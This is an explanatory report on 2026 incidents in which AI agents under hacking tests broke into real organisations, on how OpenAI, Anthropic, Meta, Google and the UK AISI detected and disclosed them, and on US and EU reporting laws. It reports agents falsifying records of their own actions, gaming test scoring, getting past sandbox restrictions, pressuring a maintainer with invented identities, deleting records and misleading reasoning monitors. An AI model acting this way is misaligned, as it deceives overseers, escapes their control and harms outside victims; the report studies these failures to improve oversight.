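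METR also found that agents had falsified part of the account of their own actions in about 7% of the records that the reviewers evaluated, though only on a small scale. Virginia's ban on deleting logs applies only to staff. When the system under investigation can alter its own records, investigators need copies that it can't access.

The reviewers and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood conclude that most agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's companion post accepts much of this. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI now says it is training models to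 recognise a broken or impossible task and stop.

The terms of the review limited what the reviewers could learn about incident handling. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and the reviewers concentrated on July 7 onwards. This period excluded the May observation and the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own network. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned remedies. The reviewers therefore can't confirm or dispute OpenAI's account of who knew what in May, or of the advice on June 27.

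OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They didn't have time to read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outside reviewers affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, although they stand by their findings. This supports a criticism by David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access.

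Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought that OpenAI's terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the reviewers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. However, it never extended the review to cover its own decisions.

### The new escalation protocol

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its companion post, published the same day, says "should have" and lists weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated and responded to early warnings among the causes of the incident. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is now adding a four-part protocol for misalignment. OpenAI does not match the parts to particular failures, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from the timeline.

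| Part of the protocol | What it will set out | Failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-based triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, and the response at each level | The advice on June 27 to let the test run |
| Escalation | How staff assess and pass on warnings from monitors or employees | The May observation that did not inform the July response |
| Ownership of the response | Which security, safety and other teams must take part | The July 5 response, which repaired the software but not the models' behaviour |
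| Decision rights | Who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart | The restart on July 7 and the slow shutdown on July 19 |

These four parts address most of the gaps visible in the timeline. It is especially good that they cover restarts, which Virginia's template omits. But OpenAI describes much of the protocol as work in progress, and it has not published the severity levels or said which job titles will hold the decision rights.

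One of OpenAI's rules already sets specific time limits. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the people paged should pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. On July 19, this rule would have stopped the agents by about 13:03, well before they were reading OpenAI's secrets, if the alert had counted as severe enough and staff could have found the right test to stop.

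The rule also reverses the burden of proof. A severe alert now stops a run unless somebody can show that it is harmless, whereas on June 27 the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. A tired or inexperienced person on call therefore no longer has to make a strong case for interrupting a colleague's research. The drawback is that more experiments will be interrupted. If false alarms are common, staff may start dismissing them just before the half hour is up, the habit O'Brien and colleagues warn about. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers the page.

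The protocol is weakest on notifying outsiders. It will specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", a qualification much like Anthropic's in 2025, and OpenAI's description includes no deadline. A response team could follow the protocol and still leave a wiki's moderators to find out for themselves whose agents were rewriting their pages.

OpenAI has said less about the people involved than about the models. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report includes none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Readers can follow what many agents were thinking minute by minute, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue or who agreed to restart it.

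On August 26 the company said its review of these processes was ongoing. Its September updates covered disclosure and the agents' past activity but did not address the review. Prosecutors may get answers first, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Sabin reports that other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents, which could include the messages that staff exchanged on June 27.

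## How other developers and testers handled similar incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each confirmed that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people during hacking tests. OpenAI disclosed two more cases, both in tests run by outsiders.

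All of these incidents except AISI's happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that several leading developers hire to measure their models' hacking skills. The models were meant to be offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson confirmed Google's case involved the same problem as the other developers'. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore treats the four companies' announcements as one failure at one supplier. That is mostly fair, but Constantin dates the incidents to May, and Anthropic's go back to January. The fault apparently went unnoticed for months across several clients.

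AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, to match what a human attacker could do. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | How it stopped | When affected outsiders heard | When the public heard | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
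| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, searching old records on July 23–24 | Nobody stopped the runs; Anthropic halted its hacking tests on July 23 | July 27, though one of three organisations was still out of reach on July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic's own choice |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August, while gathering records for METR | Nobody stopped the run | By September; no date given | September | Anthropic's own choice |
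| OpenAI model tested by Irregular | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | Irregular paused the tests; no date given | By August 4 | August 4 | OpenAI's own choice |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models tested by AISI | July 25–28 | AISI's security team, on July 28 | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | GitHub before August 4; no exact date | August 4 | AISI's own choice |
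| Meta | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, which told developers in late July | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | A press report |
| Google, three incidents | May | Irregular, which told developers in late July | The model ended each intrusion itself | No date given | September 18 | A press report |

No developer is known to have said that it went public because of a legal duty, and AISI presented its report as a way to help others learn. The table covers only what they told the public, and any of them could also have filed a confidential report with a regulator.

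Google had decided not to tell the public about the incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google heard about them at the end of July. It confirmed them about seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal was about to publish. Google, quoted by Willison, said its model had not harmed the three companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it recognised that the target was real. If so, the intrusions resembled near misses, and many definitions would not count them as incidents. But Google was judging its own conduct, and other companies using outside testers could have learned from the intrusions if Google had disclosed them in July.

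Meta also confirmed its case only after The Information reported it. According to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, The Information reported that the model had made changes to the other company's internal systems. Fortune reported that Meta promised a full retrospective, but the NPR reporter Huo (2026) called the company's first statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Two days after the statement, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask when Meta had detected the attack, when it had told the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and what its standard process was for notifying and helping affected organisations. She asked for answers by September 7.

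### An hour from alert to shutdown

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AISI responded on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

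OpenAI had needed more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests on July 19. AISI's position was easier in one respect, because its alert identified a particular testing system and the people who ran the test were available to interpret it. But AISI staff shut everything down when they had found only one harmful submission in one run, and most of the 122 runs later turned out to be fine. AISI lost some test results because of the shutdown.

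AISI does not say who gave the order to stop the tests or describe a written rule for giving it. The speed of the response suggests that the people reading the alert either had the authority to stop the tests or could quickly reach someone who did.

That hour is counted from the alert, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25, so up to three days passed before anyone at AISI knew. In that time, one agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

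AISI's general-purpose monitoring caught the traffic after the fact. The agent's use of the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub set off the alert. An agent that caused the same trouble over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI is now adding monitoring that follows tests in real time and can block actions. It also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

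### Incidents found in old records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on Thursday, July 23, although no alert had prompted it to. It stopped all its hacking tests that day after seeing signs that models might have reached the internet, and by Friday it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday, and published its account on Thursday, July 30.

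That is quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. In one, a model had taken credentials and reached a database of real company data. In another, 15 outside systems installed a harmful software package that a model had published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by July 30 had not noticed anything. The delay of up to three months left them exposed to anyone else who found the same weaknesses.

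The search also missed a case because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR's outside review, before METR had begun its investigation. They found a fourth incident in those runs, from January. Anthropic notes that the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A working way for the model to stop and call a person might have prevented the incident.

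Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is somewhat reassuring, but it is a limited test of whether a search would find an unfamiliar one. Using Claude to review Claude's conduct also carries the risk that the reviewer may repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. The first pass had the advantage of looking for physical traces of a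 connection, whatever the model believed or said it believed.

Milder cases can also fall below the threshold. In October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents on outside websites, including submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison.

Publishing quickly also left readers who saw only the first account with a milder picture of the incidents. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning that the models had mostly been misled about where they were. In September it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also added to its July account that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Publishing early was still the better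 choice, since the victims and other developers could act on the main facts at once.

Organisations other than the developers can also search their own records if they know what to look for, and a public report about another victim can be their first useful warning. After researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites. It found edits and other unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents, apparently starting in May. By then, researchers had also reported that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack.

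### Whether the first disclosure prompted the others

Anthropic says that it began its search in response to OpenAI's July 21 announcement, and that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration before the search. Irregular informed OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it told all the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI's disclosure therefore most likely led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another incident involving OpenAI's own models and of the incidents at Meta and Google.

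Irregular had notified both Meta and Google of their incidents, but each company spoke publicly only when a newspaper or website had the story. Meta confirmed its case about a week after Irregular's notices, so it may have been preparing a statement anyway. Google had more time and had already decided not to disclose its case.

AISI's case doesn't fit the chain, because its own alarm revealed the incident. OpenAI's announcement may have made AISI more willing to publish, but the dates can't show that. The other dated cases happened between January and May, and the public heard about them together because people had started looking and the developers shared a supplier. The cluster of announcements therefore doesn't mean that incidents became more common that summer.

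The dates show one missed opportunity to warn other testers. By Friday, July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when a test left it online. The next day, AISI began its own test of the model, deliberately giving it internet access. Anthropic's posts mention no warning to other testers before July 30, and it isn't publicly known whether the company was aware of AISI's plans. AISI might have gone ahead even if warned, as it already had OpenAI's announcement to consider. Still, a developer that halts its own tests of a model over a safety problem has good reason to call the model's other testers that same day.

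### Who is responsible when an outsider runs the test

In outside testing, the developer supplies the model and agrees to switch off the safeguards that would normally block hacking, while the tester usually builds the environment and runs the test, so neither controls everything that can go wrong. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the environment gave them access. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

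The companies described their share of the blame differently. Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a secure environment and that it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic called the problem a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic also listed precautions either side could have taken, such as checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs live and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

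Anthropic's position is the most useful of these, because a developer chooses its testers and can withhold a model without safeguards until the test environment is secure. Anthropic had not used that power well. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the company acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked outside tests "above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact.

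Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept certain conditions. Testers should keep the environment offline by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also make sure the task can be solved and tell the model which systems are off limits. A monitor should watch each run and, if the model goes beyond the permitted scope, alert a person and end the exercise. This last condition settles in advance the question that OpenAI's on-call staff faced on June 27.

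The published conditions cover how to stop a test much better than how to notify people. They set no deadline for a tester to inform Anthropic, and they don't make anyone responsible for contacting a victim. Practice over the summer varied accordingly. Anthropic and Google contacted the affected organisations themselves. AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to tell the users the agents had approached. For the Irregular case, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "affected third parties were notified", without saying who notified them or when.

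Notice to the developers also varied. AISI contained its incident on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3, the day before publishing. For those six days, OpenAI had no particular reason to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved the same way elsewhere. AISI may have wanted to understand the records first, but a short preliminary message would have taken little effort.

OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on stop conditions with outside testers and to set up clearer processes for notification and escalation. A few lines in a contract could settle most of this. They could authorize whoever is watching the test to end it, require same-day notice to the other party, and name one party to contact victims, since each might otherwise assume the other had done so.

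METR may be able to establish how these arrangements worked at Anthropic. By September the two had signed an agreement for an eight-week investigation, which they can extend. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Its scope is broader than that of the review of the Hugging Face intrusion, which did not cover OpenAI's own decisions. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention access to Irregular's staff or files, so METR may hear only Anthropic's account of the misunderstanding.

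## Reporting duties in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so its reporting duties come from the states. California's incident reporting law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that it did not require the company to report the attack. The EU's reporting duty is wider.

### What California requires

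Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

The law's reporting duty depends on catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

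Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

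*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that late amendments narrowed the list of reportable incidents, so that the theft of weights and the loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. A developer whose most dangerous model has been stolen therefore does not have to tell the state until someone has been killed or injured. Only the deception category can apply before any harm has happened, which makes it the closest the law comes to covering near misses.

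Few of the earlier cases would have to be reported under California's law. The flattering ChatGPT update involved neither theft nor a loss of control as the law defines it. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people, fewer than the 50 required by the law's definition of catastrophe. The 2025 hacking campaign came before the law took effect, but a repeat would probably fall outside it too, unless the damage approached $1 billion. The duty mostly excludes misuse by paying customers because California wrote it for catastrophes.

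A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law sets no deadline for discovering an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report one after it happens. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and under a rule like this the reporting period would arguably have started only then.

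The report can be very short. The reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the developer to say what caused the incident, who suffered harm or what it has done to prevent another. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

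Members of the public can also report incidents, through the same Cal OES portal that developers use. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. California has created incident reporting without the matching incident response, as the Frontier Model Forum uses those terms. The reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand more information or order a repair, and it does not require anyone to notify victims.

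### Who sees the reports, and who can be fined

The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The copies they send may omit whatever companies describe as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain very little, because Cal OES takes a narrow view of what counts and there are so few frontier developers that it will be hard to describe an incident in any detail without revealing whose it was. The California Department of Technology might produce a more useful document. According to the California Legislature's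 analysis of the bill, it must assess new evidence every year from the same date and recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For a company just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Another law firm, O'Melveny, describes the penalties as applying to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model therefore has the same duty to report an incident but apparently faces no fine under this law if it fails to do so.

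The state also has trouble finding out about violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a serious danger and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, but an employee still has to notice the problem and be willing to take the risk of reporting it.

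In an early complaint, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation concerned OpenAI's safety framework, not an incident. The attorney general's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

The law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to follow what it has written. A developer could therefore break the law by ignoring its published procedure, even if the event was not reportable. This gives companies a reason to follow their procedures, but also to keep them vague.

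### What New York and Illinois share with California

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to an Institute for Law & AI analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The three laws therefore share the same gaps, and a company that decides an event is not reportable in California can reach the same conclusion in New York and Illinois.

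New York's law requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The shorter deadline will matter in a catastrophe, but it does not apply to an intrusion that falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

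The laws also restrict what officials can do with some of the information they collect. Arnold and Llerena object that some states are not allowed to freely share what they learn from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, giving the example of findings kept within an Illinois agency. Those assessments could contain early signs of a danger to national security, which a state agency has little ability to handle alone.

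### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena checked the intrusion against the shared definition. They ruled out three of the four categories because each requires a kind of actual harm that hadn't occurred. The remaining category, deception, has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

| Condition | Reasons to think the intrusion met it | Reasons for doubt |
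|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, and in July nobody outside knew whether they had hidden it |
| It happened outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment, not inviting deception or an attack on a real company | The agents were taking a hacking test with their usual safeguards off |
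| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a complex attack by themselves | Most improvements in AI add to what agents could do, and this attack injured nobody and cost little |

They thought the intrusion arguably met the condition about tests, and that the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Because they had some doubt about every condition, they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

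California's law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, so a developer can't escape the reporting duty just because something went wrong during an evaluation. Excluding all evaluations would make the law miss most of the incidents of 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it gives the simpler explanation that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

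The case for a reporting duty has become stronger since July. Arnold and Llerena had no evidence that the agents had concealed anything, but METR and Redwood Research later found falsified records and a plan to disguise cheating, which are hard to describe as anything but deception aimed at the developer.

It is still uncertain whether the intrusion meets the condition about catastrophic risk. Two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading a developer's control, describe it fairly well. But it falls short on scale, since the law is about models that could kill dozens of people or do $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents working together to break into a company's servers could be evidence that such damage has become more likely, but stealing files from an AI company is arguably a long way from a disaster of that size, and SB 53 has no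 test for deciding between these views.

Arnold and Llerena also object to how the definition is designed. A developer must establish that its model was deceptive and that the danger has increased before it has to report, but officials need reports partly to find out those things. In practice, the company involved makes the first judgement, with the least outside scrutiny, when it has the most to lose from finding that it must report.

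#### The official view

At a joint informational hearing of California's legislature on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the news site that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its review, so Snow's judgement was based on less evidence than outsiders have now. No court has ruled on the agency's interpretation of the law. But this is the office that receives the reports, so a developer facing a similar choice could reasonably rely on its view.

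At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The reports are confidential and the first summary isn't due until 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether Cal OES has received any.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. This contact was voluntary. Voluntary contact can be faster, but it lets the company choose what to tell officials.

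Another SB 53 requirement might have produced some information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The July intrusion came from such internal use. But the duty covers only assessments that developers have actually made. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a law sets no minimum standard for such assessments, companies have an incentive to do them less thoroughly or skip them.

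### What California learned by asking

Since no report was due, California had to use its investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Press reports around the same time indicated that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

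Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit accuses the company of stonewalling investigators and endangering other organisations' computer systems (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is far more than the number of cases OpenAI has described in public. However, "lost control" could cover anything from a serious intrusion to an agent briefly reaching a web page it shouldn't have. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about,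 and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may dispute this account in court.

If the allegation is accurate, a subpoena is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. This one came months after the events, covered only one company, and began a legal dispute in which OpenAI had reason to say as little as possible. The attorney general also had to know about the events before he could ask about them, and he knew mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed them publicly.

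The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These older laws let the state argue that OpenAI misled the public and created a danger, without having to prove that any incident met the definition of a critical safety incident. They may allow California to punish OpenAI's conduct, but they don't specify when developers must report incidents.

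### What California may change

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also connects the request with the Hugging Face attack. A company that has already disclosed its worst incident stands to gain from a rule that makes its competitors do the same, but that isn't an argument against the rule.

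On September 18 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by November 16. He wanted the list of reportable events to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). He also asked how the state could require a "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems in an emergency, an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

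The agencies' proposals came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them:

- Expand the reporting of safety incidents.
- Require developers to have verified protocols for containing a model and shutting it down.
- Let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout a model's development and use.
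- Allow the state to cap the development of AI that can design its own successors.

The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry out these recommendations, and Newsom has suggested a special session to do so. Two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither requires a company to report an incident, although an auditor might discover one.

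The shutdown power would be the largest change to incident handling, because it would give an outsider the right to make decisions during an incident for the first time. It would also depend heavily on prompt reporting. Under the current 15-day rule, a developer could lawfully report an attack like the one on Hugging Face long after it had ended. To stop a model during an incident, a state would need to hear about it within hours and have staff who could judge whether shutting down was safe.

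### Federal promises and bills

The main federal commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could help a company notice that it had ignored its own warnings, but none of these deadlines covers reporting incidents to a government.

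Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, remain proposals. *To Do* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, urged Congress to pass an earlier bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. That bill, which did not pass, would have standardised how the government tracks AI incidents and monitors vulnerabilities specific to AI, with work by the federal AI Safety Institute.

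Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts reporting standards for these incidents that are at least roughly as strict as California's, Cal OES may designate them, even if they do not require any report to California. Developers can then follow the federal standards instead. This would spare companies from filing the same report twice, but California might not get the information unless federal officials chose to share it.

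### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

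The Act's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
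- serious harm to property or the environment

In the EU, one death is enough for a serious incident, and a violation of rights that injures nobody may be enough too. If Virginia's hypothetical fraud-detection system ran in an EU country and unlawfully discriminated against the applicants it flagged, that could count as a serious incident. No version of that case would come close to meeting California's threshold.

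Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later search for the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, a step with no equivalent in California's law.

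For now, though, Article 73 has little to apply to. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Systems in areas such as hiring and benefits now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but they include the criteria for which systems are high-risk, and without those it is hard to say who has to report.

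The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

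The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Type of incident | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
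| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days |
| Updates | No fixed interval | At least every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

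Signatories to the Code also report much more detail than SB 53 requires. They describe the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved and their response so far, and later add an analysis of the root cause. They also include any data they have on near misses that seem connected with the incident, though a near miss on its own doesn't require a report.

OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI would have had until July 25, five days after it linked its agents to the attack, to send a first notice. Whether it applied is open to dispute, because the Act regulates models on the EU market and the most capable of the models involved was unreleased. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm, which OpenAI could say had not occurred.

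Still, these doubts are narrower than those about SB 53. OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki suggests that the EU's system can lead companies to report incidents that California's misses. Nobody died in that case, and by Mission Local's account SB 53 did not cover it. Outsiders don't know how complete or prompt the report was, because the EU's system is also largely confidential.

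Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. The Act still binds the company, but Meta has to show compliance in some other way, and it has no agreed number of days for reporting "without undue delay".

### Official channels elsewhere

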